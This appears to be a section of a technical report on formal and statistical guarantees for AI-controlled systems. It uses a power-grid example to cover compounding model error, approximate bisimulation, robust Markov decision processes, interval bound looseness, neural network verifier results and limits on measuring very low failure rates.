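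Two small worlds prove that the exact bound can't be improved. The first has two states, each of which always leads back to itself. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none, so a run that starts in the rewarding state has a value of 100. The second world is identical, except that the rewarding state leads to the other state with probability ε at each step. For ε = 0.01 this lowers the value to 50.25, and the difference is exactly the bound. If the first world is the model of a power grid and the second is the real grid, the model predicts that the lines will stay within their ratings forever, while the real grid fails permanently after 100 steps on average. This example adds rewards to the one in which one system enters a blackout state with probability ε and the other never does.

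Lobel and Parr explain the result by treating the discount as a 1% chance that the run ends at each step. The model error raises this chance to 1.99%, which about halves the expected length of the run, and a better proof can't remove that effect. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from how people train the model rather than from better analysis.

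### Linear or quadratic growth

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same lemma as linear in the horizon, writing the bound as the maximum value times 1/(1 − γ) times the one-step error. This is mathematically consistent with quadratic growth, because the maximum value is itself proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The error grows quadratically in reward units and linearly as a share of the maximum value.

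The linear description applies to a guarantee about harm. A probability can't exceed 1 however long the run is, so only the number of chances to go wrong grows, and the bound starts out as Tε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) still uses this simple form, capped at 1. The capped bound is loosest when T = 1/ε, where it gives 1 and the exact bound gives about 0.63.

In the grid example, the error bound depends on whether the score counts violations or only records whether one occurred. Suppose ε = 0.0001 and the score is the undiscounted number of five-minute periods in which the lines stay within their ratings. Lobel and Parr's formula for this case is T − (1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε. Over one day, the model's predicted score can be wrong by at most 4.1 of the 288 periods, or 1.4%. The model term for "any violation today" was about twice as large, at 2.8%, because the count still includes the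 periods before a failure. Over a year of 105,120 periods, the older bound is about 552,500 periods, more than five times the total, and the exact bound is about 95,100. A guarantee about average performance therefore stays useful somewhat longer than a guarantee of no failures, but neither is useful after a year.

A model can also be trained to predict a run's final score directly, without simulating each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* compares this approach with step-by-step simulation. The direct model has a single error, which is not multiplied by the number of steps. However, establishing this error requires complete runs, and for a guarantee that covers a year of grid operation, each run would take a year.

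### What the one-step error measures

Learned models have a reputation for compounding errors. Luo and colleagues say that researchers often ran a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time because of the quadratic bound. Jiang finds the reputation puzzling, since linear growth is the best possible in general and model-free methods do no better. Jiang's explanation is that the problem is probably the size of the one-step error, not how it accumulates.

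The lemma requires a small total variation distance. Most large learned models predict a single next state, and developers train them to keep the squared distance between that prediction and the real next state small. As with the earlier forecast of 30,000 megawatts, such a model can be off by very little at every step and still have an ε close to 1. Jiang also cites a 2017 finding by Talvitie that models trained on raw pixels easily generate pictures that the real system could never produce. The model then has to continue from a state it has no data on.

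Measurements fit this account. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models over increasing numbers of steps. MoSim's errors were fairly low at first and then grew exponentially, while the other three models' errors changed much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest. Exponential growth is compatible with the linear bound, because the bound applies to the probability that the model and the world have diverged, which grows at most linearly. The lemma does not limit how far apart they drift after that, which depends on whether the system damps disturbances. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists compounding error as an unsolved problem and says that no known remedy eliminates it. One remedy, regularly correcting the prediction with new observations, helps a planner but is less useful to a verifier that has to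 give a guarantee for the whole horizon before the system starts.

Squared distance is a justified measure when nearby states have similar values. Jiang's condition is that the values of two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. An error of one megawatt then changes the value by at most L, even if ε is 1. This condition describes the grid well on most evenings. It fails near a limit, since a line that goes from 99.9% to 100.1% of its rating goes from following the rule to breaking it. A safety specification consists largely of such limits, so L may be very large in the states that matter for safety.

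The note also contains an exact equation from which the bound follows. The value error equals γ/(1 − γ) times the model's average error in predicting the next state's value, taken over the states the policy actually visits. Errors matter in this equation only if they change the value, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. The equation can therefore be used to distinguish the two grids at the end of the previous section, one with a line that fails less often than its model predicts and one that slips into a blackout. But using it requires the true transition probabilities, which nobody has.

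Training by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible under the model, controls another measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's. Jiang uses Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). Because KL divergence adds up from step to step, one can apply the inequality once to the whole run. If the divergence is at most κ at each of T steps, the total variation distance between the two distributions over histories is at most √(Tκ/2), which grows only with the square root of T.

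The gain can be large. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that demand rises in the next five minutes, and the true chance is 50.1%. Then ε is 0.001, as in the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues, and the usual bound over 1,000 steps is 0.63. But κ is only about 0.000002, so the histories are at most 0.032 apart. An observer needs a very long record to notice small errors about common events. The same is not true of errors about rare events, and harm mostly comes from rare events. If the real grid has a 0.001 chance per step of a failure that the model rules out, the divergence is infinite in one direction, and in the other it gives a bound of 0.71, which is worse than 0.63.

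### Properties with a deadline

Once developers fix the policy, the grid becomes a Markov chain. Model checkers attach labels to the states, such as "overload" or "blackout", and express requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of labels. Its basic words are "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". A requirement can have a deadline, as in "no blackout within 288 steps", or no deadline, as in "after a line failure, power eventually returns".

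Researchers compare two chains using approximate bisimulation, which pairs states that behave almost alike. In the most common form, ε-bisimulation, paired states carry the same labels. If one state in a pair moves into some set of states with probability p, the other moves to partners of those states with probability at least p − ε. The two chains need not have the same states, so an engineer can compare a grid model that contains every household with one that contains only districts. A plain total variation distance between those two models would make no sense.

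Bian and Abate proved that if the first k steps decide whether a property holds, its probabilities from two paired states differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. Spork and colleagues point out that this bound is tight but approaches 1 too quickly to be useful over long horizons.

The bound can be nearly exact. *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL* (Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino, 2023) compares an ideal padlock, which never opens without its code, with a real one that has a five-digit code. An attacker tries one random code per step and never repeats a failed one. The first try succeeds with probability 1/100,000. If all earlier tries have failed, the thousandth succeeds with probability 1/99,001. After 1,000 tries, the padlock is open with a probability of exactly 0.01. The paper's theorem multiplies the largest error of any single step, 1/99,001, by 1,001 steps,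 which gives a bound of about 0.0101.

The bound is so tight because every difference between the two padlocks is a break-in, and an open padlock never closes again. But most of the grid's model errors are harmless, and the grid can recover from many of the others, so the same kind of calculation will usually be much too pessimistic there.

After 100,000 tries the real padlock is certainly open, so a comparison without a step limit has to treat the two padlocks as completely different. Bartoletti and colleagues accept this and compare only limited runs, as cryptographers do. No code is safe against unlimited guessing, so a cryptographic proof covers only attackers with a limited number of steps. They also reject discounting, because it would place a secure system very close to one that an attacker can break after a moderate number of steps, just because the break-in comes late. The same objection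 applies to discounted guarantees for the grid. With γ = 0.99, a permanent blackout that is certain to begin at step 1,000 lowers the value by only 0.004 out of 100. The discounted bound stays informative over an endless run because it hardly counts anything beyond the first few hundred steps.

The number of steps also depends on how long each step is. If the grid's controller acted every minute instead of every five, a day would have 1,440 steps, and the same ε per step would describe a much worse model. In *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a step length by comparing systems that can change at any moment. They allow one tolerance for where the system goes next and another for how soon it leaves its current state, and derive bounds for properties with a time limit.

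### Properties without a deadline

Without a deadline, even a tiny ε can change the probability of reaching a goal from 0 to 1. Spork and colleagues give an example with three states, each within ε of the other two, from which the system eventually reaches its goal with probability ½, 0 and 1. This holds for every ε above zero. It happens because the comparison pairs states that can still reach the goal with states that can't. The difference at any single step is only ε, but its effect can accumulate over an endless run.

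The remedy is to give a separate label to the states from which the goal is out of reach. Model checkers usually identify these states anyway, before they compute anything else. Let N be the number of steps until the run either reaches the goal or enters a state from which it never can. For two paired states, the probabilities of ever reaching the goal then differ by at most

ε · E(N),

where E(N) is the average of N. The total length of the run no longer matters. What counts is how long the outcome stays open, because a model error after that point can't change it. Spork and colleagues prove that this bound is tight as well. In their example, the outcome is settled after 1/p steps on average, and the two probabilities are ½ and ½ − ε/p.

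Suppose an emergency on the grid ends either with full restoration or with a blackout from which the system cannot recover by itself. If it lasts ten steps on average and ε is 0.0001, the model's probability of restoration is wrong by at most 0.001, even though the property has no deadline. With 50 emergencies a year, the union bound gives 0.05 for all of them together, whereas the model term for a full year was 0.99997. The 0.05 is somewhat too low for a fair comparison because it leaves out errors about how often emergencies begin, but it shows how much tighter the bound can be when the property concerns episodes that end.

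The result goes back to work on control. In *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) explain that earlier guarantees of this kind were practical only for limited periods, because the loss from model error grew with the horizon. Their method accounts for this error when choosing the policy and gives a lower bound on the probability of success that holds without a time limit. The bound covers every requirement that a finite stretch of behaviour can fulfil, such as "stay within the limits until the repair is complete". They also use two tolerances, one for probabilities and one for the distance between measured outputs. The second allows for small errors, such as a model predicting 30,000 megawatts when demand is 30,001.

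The condition on labels has to hold in reality as well as in the model, so the bound is small only if the model is right about which outcomes are final. Suppose the model treats a restored grid as permanently safe, but the real grid can still fail. The two states then have different labels and can't be partners, so every move into that state adds its full probability to ε.

### What an endless guarantee depends on

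A deadline, a discount and an early outcome each limit the number of steps at which a model error can affect the answer. The limit is T for a deadline, about 1/(1 − γ) for a discount and E(N) for an early outcome. The bound stays informative as long as this number is well below 1/ε. For an ε of 0.0001, that means well below 10,000 steps, which is about five weeks on the grid.

Some requirements have no such limit, such as the requirement that every overload, for as long as the grid exists, is followed by a return to normal. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) studies requirements of this kind in a setting where an opponent can choose some of the moves, much as a cautious world model leaves some of the world's responses open. It shows that the bounds for discounted rewards don't help here, because they become trivial as the discount disappears.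 However, if the model and reality allow exactly the same transitions and differ only in their probabilities, the error in the answer shrinks to zero as ε does. Without this condition, the answers can differ by 1 even as ε goes to zero.

Chatterjee considers the condition realistic in many cases, because engineers often know which variables can change at a given moment and only have to estimate the probabilities. That is plausible for software or a communication protocol. But a model of a power grid, and even more so of a society, may omit transitions that nobody thought of, which is one of the main reasons to worry about it.

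Developers can at least check whether a small change in transition probabilities could sharply change a comparison between states. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, describe three states, one of which is at a distance of 0.05 from each of the other two. When they change the transition probabilities slightly, one of these distances grows in proportion to the change, and the other jumps to 1. They give an efficient algorithm that detects such jumps in advance with little extra computation. They also prove that, for two states that behave identically, no jump can occur if and only if the two can be run side by side so that they end up in the same state with probability 1, after which their earlier histories make no difference. Passing this test shows that a small enough error is harmless, but not how small it has to be.

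This helps little with the simplest safety requirement, that a blackout never happens. If every state in the model has some small chance of leading to a blackout, and the grid runs forever, the model's probability of an eventual blackout is 1. The real grid's probability is also 1, so the model's answer is exactly right but of no use to the regulator. The regulator needs to know how likely a blackout is within a year, and that again requires bounding the error over 105,120 steps.

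## Sound over-approximation and the looseness it adds

The main way to handle model error is to verify the policy against a set of models instead of a single one. If the set always contains the truth, the guarantee is sound and the model term drops out of the combined inequality, but v has to cover the worst case that the set allows. The guarantee is useful if that worst case is tolerable. Soundness alone is easy to achieve with a model that allows anything to happen at any moment, but the worst case under that model is a blackout within five minutes.

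### Sets instead of single models

Economists call uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, when nobody can attach well-founded probabilities to the possibilities, as with the households' response to a new tariff. A credal set represents such uncertainty as a collection of probability distributions, without assigning weights to them. An interval Markov chain is a simple version that gives a lowest and a highest probability for each move between states. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) explains the usual reading, in which the environment picks any distribution within these limits each time the system visits a state, and the system then moves at random according to it.

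A cautious verifier treats the environment as an opponent. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a game in which the agent picks actions and an imaginary player called nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the agent. For a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, let W_n(s) be the highest probability of breaking a rule within n steps from state s. It is 1 if s already breaks a rule. Otherwise W_0(s) = 0, and

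W_n(s) = max over p in U(s) of Σ p(s′) W_{n−1}(s′),

where U(s) is the set of next-step distributions that the model allows. With intervals, the maximum is easy to find. Give every possible next state its lowest probability, then hand out the remainder to the most dangerous states first. Suppose the next state is normal with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99, an overload with a probability between 0.005 and 0.08, and a blackout with a probability of at most 0.001. Nature then picks 0.001 for the blackout, 0.08 for the overload and 0.919 for normal operation. If the real distribution always lies within the limits, nature could have picked it at every step, so the real risk over T steps is at most W_T.

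Such a set can contain information that ε lacks. Two grids discussed earlier shared an ε of 0.0001. In the first, a line fails less often than the model predicts, and the second can black out even though its model rules this out. For the first grid, an engineer could state that the line fails with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.0003 per step and that everything else in the model is exact. The verifier then uses the less favourable end of that interval and adds nothing for other errors. For the second grid, the interval for a blackout must include 0.0001, and the worst-case probability of a blackout over a year is 0.99997, which is correct.

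The gain disappears if the set is vague. Suppose the engineer knows only that the truth is within a total variation distance of ε from some model. The set then includes models that move a probability of ε to a blackout at every step, so v rises to at least 1 − (1 − ε)^T and now includes the error that the model term used to cover.

Using intervals also doesn't by itself make a model sound. Zacchia Lun and colleagues use them to compress an 11-state chain into a three-state one, but the analyst picks the distributions, and an error term remains. Their method lowers the largest one-step error from 0.06 to 0.05. Over 20 steps, the standard formula gives bounds of 0.71 and 0.64, respectively.

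### The cost of a fresh choice at every step

The calculation of W_n lets nature choose in each state independently of its choices in other states, a property called rectangularity. Suilen and colleagues illustrate it with three unknown probabilities. In their rectangular set, each probability can take any value between 0.1 and 0.9, regardless of the other two. In their non-rectangular set, one of the other two always equals the first and the remaining one is always twice the first, so a single number determines all three.

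Suppose a fleet of electric vans on the grid charges during one five-minute period a day, but nobody knows which. The charging causes a violation with probability 0.0001, so the daily risk is 0.0001 whichever period it is. A rectangular model can't limit the vans to one charge a day unless its state records whether they have already charged. Without that record, the worst case has the vans charging in all 288 periods. The resulting bound of 1 − 0.9999^288, or about 0.028, is sound but 284 times too high.

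Researchers accept this pessimism because it makes the calculation practical. The verifier can find the worst case one state at a time when choices are independent, but when they are linked, the worst choice in one state depends on the choices in all the others. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, even for convex sets, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give a new proof of this hardness and describe rectangular sets as tractable but conservative. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies a compromise in which some states share parameters but the step-by-step calculation still works.

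Rectangularity adds no looseness when the same choice is worst in every state. If a higher failure rate makes every state more dangerous, the worst case uses the highest rate each time, so requiring a single fixed rate would give the same result. The pessimism is also appropriate when the unknown quantity really can change at every step, for instance because an attacker controls it.

### How looseness compounds

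If x is a number between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lower and upper limits of each quantity, returns [−1, 1]. This result is sound because it contains 0, but it is loose because the calculation treats the two copies of x as unrelated. For a substation that receives between zero and one gigawatt and passes all of it on, the same calculation allows for a surplus or shortage of up to one gigawatt.

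One remedy is to track where the uncertainty came from. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In this form, an x between 0 and 1 is written as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Both copies of x in x − x contain the same e, so it cancels and the result is exactly 0.

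In reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach, the loss can grow at every step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example of this "wrapping effect". A system has two coordinates. Each step turns its state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a disturbance of at most ε. The true state always stays within about 4.7ε of the origin. The verifier, however, describes the possible states by an upright box. After a turn of 45 degrees, a square box fits only into an upright box that is about 1.41 times as wide. The system shrinks the box to 0.85 of its size, the wrapping widens it by 1.41, and the result is growth by a factor of 1.2 per step. After t steps the box reaches

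2.5ε(1.2^t − 1)

in each direction. With a disturbance of one megawatt, that is 13 megawatts after ten steps and about 23,000 after fifty. The real system has stayed within five.

A disk would have avoided the problem, because turning a disk doesn't change its shape. In the same example, the disk's radius never exceeds 4.7ε. Boxes also avoid this loss when each coordinate decays at its own rate without mixing with the others, as in the memory of some recent language-model designs such as Mamba. How quickly a bound deteriorates therefore depends on both the system and how well the verifier's shapes suit it. As an example of a severe mismatch, Xie and Alanwar construct a small recurrent network whose real states stay within a range proportional to ε, while the interval bounds settle at a width of at least 0.94, however small ε is.

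Passing intervals through the layers of a neural network has the same effect. Suppose one layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next recovers x and y by taking half the sum and half the difference of those results. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the first layer's outputs lie between −2 and 2. The interval calculation then puts the recovered x and y between −2 and 2, a range twice as wide as the true one. Ten such pairs of layers leave x and y unchanged but widen their intervals by a factor of 1,024.

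*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) confirms that interval bounds can grow exponentially even in linear models. In its experiments, affine arithmetic, which tracks shared uncertainties much as zonotopes do, gave nearly optimal bounds in reasonable time, while doubleton arithmetic was also nearly optimal but took unacceptably long even on a small image network. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

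### What neural network verifiers can prove now

The leading tools start from bounds like these and split the inputs into smaller regions wherever the bounds are too loose. This can remove the looseness, but the number of regions may grow very quickly. An annual competition compares the tools on standard problems, many of which test whether small changes to an input could alter a network's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes results for image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. The strongest tool had 1,000 seconds per image to prove that no allowed change to the pixels would alter a correct label. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which it succeeded.

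| Image set and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The first two rows help distinguish a fragile network from a weak proof. If the network labels the undecided images correctly, then in each row it labels about 11% of all images correctly but would mislabel them after some allowed change. The wide network seems no more fragile than the other. Its certified accuracy is lower because the verifier ran out of time twice as often.

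The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the properties checked for it concern changes to the pixels of particular images. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. In the language benchmark, the networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units and take each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, produced by a separate language model that the proof doesn't cover. One benchmark, close to the grid example, uses networks that predict how to operate a power system. The tools check whether the predictions could violate limits on lines, generators or voltages by more than a set tolerance when demand changes slightly. Each check covers one decision, while the grid controller makes 105,120 a year.

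Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winning tool, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for a new, unfinished tool. Many verification algorithms also model networks with exact real numbers, but the networks run on rounded ones, so a result close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

For large language models, even stating the set of inputs is difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a black-box verifier would, in the worst case, have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token sequences. The alternative is to limit the inputs to a structured set that a formula or grammar can describe. One could also bound how much each layer can magnify a change, but the paper notes that these bounds become too pessimistic when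 multiplied across layers. If each of 12 layers could double a change, the combined bound would be a factor of 4,096, even if no input triggers the worst case in every layer.

### Compact proofs and unexplained errors

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by first working out how a network functions. They trained 151 very small one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found that the networks give exponentially more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. They used this to write 102 kinds of proof, each giving a lower bound on accuracy.

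| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each part of the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

These guarantees are all for the same accurate networks. The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next one cuts the work by only a factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The crudest version guarantees an accuracy of about 0.0003%, while random guessing would be right once in 64 tries.

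Much of the looseness comes from small errors that nobody can explain. To save work, a proof can replace a large matrix with a simple approximation and bound the error. One part of the network multiplies several matrices together, and a simple approximation of their product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee trivial. As with x − x, the calculation ignored how its parts were related. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case, which would be tighter but would no longer be sound bounds.

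Later work has applied formal bounds to parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. It also finds that results on small models can mislead, because a bounding method that beat plain intervals on small models did worse than plain intervals on GPT-2.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to read its features. They prove upper bounds on how far a substitute can depart from the original when synonyms replace words in the input. In GPT-2, the bounds grow in later layers, but so do the differences that actual attacks produce, so looseness in the proof doesn't explain all of the growth. Retraining one substitute with the verifier's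 bound in the objective reduced the certified difference by about 90%. However, today's verifiers can't carry a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct the set separately at each layer, and their results don't combine into a guarantee for GPT-2 as a whole.

### The dispute over world models

A network's weights are fully known, but critics of guarantee-based proposals doubt that anyone can build a sound and useful set for the outside world. Andrew Dickson argues that for the most serious threats, neither the models nor the data on starting conditions will be available soon. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, Dickson says, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of one very simple cell was close to the limit of what was possible, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting state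 would also be a huge task, since a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Nora Ammann replies that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 degrees can be right without giving the temperature. Similarly, Ammann argues, showing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a whole body. It would be enough to model how every protein in the virus interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, and show that none of these interactions lets the virus in.

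The mathematics supports Ammann's general point about soundness. A set of models can start from a set of possible initial states, so incomplete data doesn't make it false. But a sound prediction can still be useless, as "below 50 degrees" is if the equipment fails at 45. And if the real system doubles a small difference at every step, an uncertainty of one megawatt in the starting state grows to more than 1,000 after ten steps. Better shapes or proofs can't remove that growth, because it comes from the system itself. Dickson's objection about starting conditions is therefore strong for chaotic systems and weak for systems in which differences fade. Ammann accepts part of this, and recommends guarantees for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids, but not for chatbots.

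The virus example is harder to defend. Its soundness depends on a complete list of the ways to cause harm, and Dickson mentions that gene editing could bypass cell entry by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The check of each pair would also have to be extremely reliable. With, say, ten viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, there are 50,000 pairs. If the check misses a dangerous pair with a probability of one in 100,000, the union bound for the whole virus is 0.5. Ammann concedes that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Society may well be able to tolerate that, since it would mean forgoing a treatment, not suffering an epidemic.

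Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds has elsewhere called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be non-vacuous, and has asked for a demonstration. The first objection is correct about soundness, since no step in the calculation of W_T shows that the real probabilities lie within the intervals. Explicit intervals are still useful, though, because observations can contradict them. The second objection, about usefulness, is too broad. The certified image classifiers have bounds that are sound, apart from rounding and software bugs, and far from vacuous. But nobody has produced a comparable result for human behaviour or open-ended conversation, and the compounding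 described above is a reason to expect difficulty.

Omohundro answers that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify whatever systems they find. A complex neural network may compute anything, as long as a simple gatekeeper checks a proof before any output affects the world. For machines that synthesise DNA, Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and that the machines make only those.

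This treats the AI as a system that might output anything, which is sound but is the coarsest possible over-approximation. It is still useful because the gatekeeper blocks all but a few of those outputs. The list avoids the need for a formal model of the human body, but the board could still approve a harmful sequence, and η has to include that risk. The machine in the laboratory also has to match the one in the proof. Design helps in less extreme cases too, such as the networks that Ladner and Althoff retrained with the verifier's bound.

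Designing a system to be easy to verify helps much less with the parts of the world that nobody designed. Engineers can choose a grid controller that suits the verifier and give it a short list of permitted instructions. But on a cold evening even the instruction "change nothing" may be unsafe, so the guarantee still needs bounds on electricity demand. Engineers can't redesign several million households to make those bounds easy to prove, so they have to estimate them from past behaviour.

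## Bounds learned from data

When engineers estimate a bound on electricity demand from past data, five mild winters in a row would make almost any demand model look safe. A statistical guarantee allows for such unlucky samples by including a confidence parameter, δ, as well as an error bound, ε. In the usual form, called probably approximately correct (PAC), the error is at most ε ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably") over the draw of the data.

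Both numbers are defined for one particular distribution. The data must be independent draws from it, and the error is an average over further draws from it. A PAC bound on the demand model therefore limits its average error over evenings like those in the records, in the same proportions. The combined inequality requires a stronger bound, because its ε has to hold in every state the policy can reach.

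### What δ and ε cost

A system that fails with probability p per trial passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure:

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. This gives the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. The numbers of trials needed are:

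| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 690,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 69 million | 138 million |

Cutting the chance of a false guarantee, δ, from one in twenty to one in a million takes less than five times as many trials, but cutting the failure rate, ε, by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many.

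Measuring the probability of a common event takes even more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations. To estimate the chance that demand rises in the next five minutes to within 0.0001 (ε) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), engineers would need about 184 million observations of the grid in the same state.

Ruling out a moderate failure rate takes a manageable number of samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 harmful prompts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence. AdvBench, a common set of such prompts, has 520. Lower failure rates require many more samples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield, a program that checks a learning agent's actions before the agent takes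 them. The researchers wanted to guarantee a safety probability of 0.9999 at each step with δ = 0.01, but they couldn't run enough samples in a reasonable time. With 5,000 samples they reached about 0.999, the same figure that fell to 37% over a thousand steps in the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues. If a shield relies on fresh samples at every step, each step also adds its own δ. After 100 steps the δs sum to 1, and the union bound no longer gives any confidence.

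### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft software has to be far more reliable than any of this. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the traditional requirement as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for flights of one to ten hours. Software doesn't wear out, so they treat a failure as the arrival of an input that triggers a design fault. If each input has the same chance of triggering one, the probability of failure grows with the number of inputs, as the model term does with the number of steps.

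A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers with one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examine two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how fast a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to run several separately written versions and combine their outputs by vote. This works in theory if the versions fail independently, but no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

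Faster testing helps more, at least for slow systems like the grid controller, which makes only twelve decisions an hour. If each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula would give an average wait of about 380 years for the same ten-hour target. However, tests at that speed have to run in a simulator, and they can't detect errors in the simulator itself.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly concludes that combining tests with structural models and evidence of good engineering practice raises the reliability that one can validate, but not by enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level, even though another part notes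 that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These results are a good argument for proofs, since a proof can establish a v of 10⁻⁹ without any tests. But ε and η describe the real grid, so evidence about them is subject to the same statistical limits. The regulator's limit of 0.1% per year left each of the three terms about one part in 3,000 per year. By the rule of three, showing this for η from experience alone would take 9,000 years of operation without harm. A thousand grids could supply that in nine years if they were similar enough for their records to be combined. Otherwise, engineers need other grounds, such as physical limits on how fast demand can change, and the guarantee depends on those grounds being sound.

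### Guarantees from the training data

Developers would also like to use training data as evidence. The difficulty is that a network's error on those data is biased, because training selected the network for doing well on exactly those examples. A generalisation bound corrects for this. Suppose L bits are enough to describe the trained network. At most 2^L networks have such a description, and a union bound over all of them gives, for n independent examples,

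true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Even with no training error, the bound is below 1 only if the model's description takes fewer than about three bits per training example. Simply listing the parameters of a network with a million 32-bit parameters, trained on 60,000 images, takes 533 bits per example. The bound on the network's error rate is then about 14, which is vacuous.

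For a long time, most bounds for real networks were vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the classical bounds vacuous. They also cite experiments in which large networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly. Any bound that covers everything such a network could learn has to allow for this memorisation.

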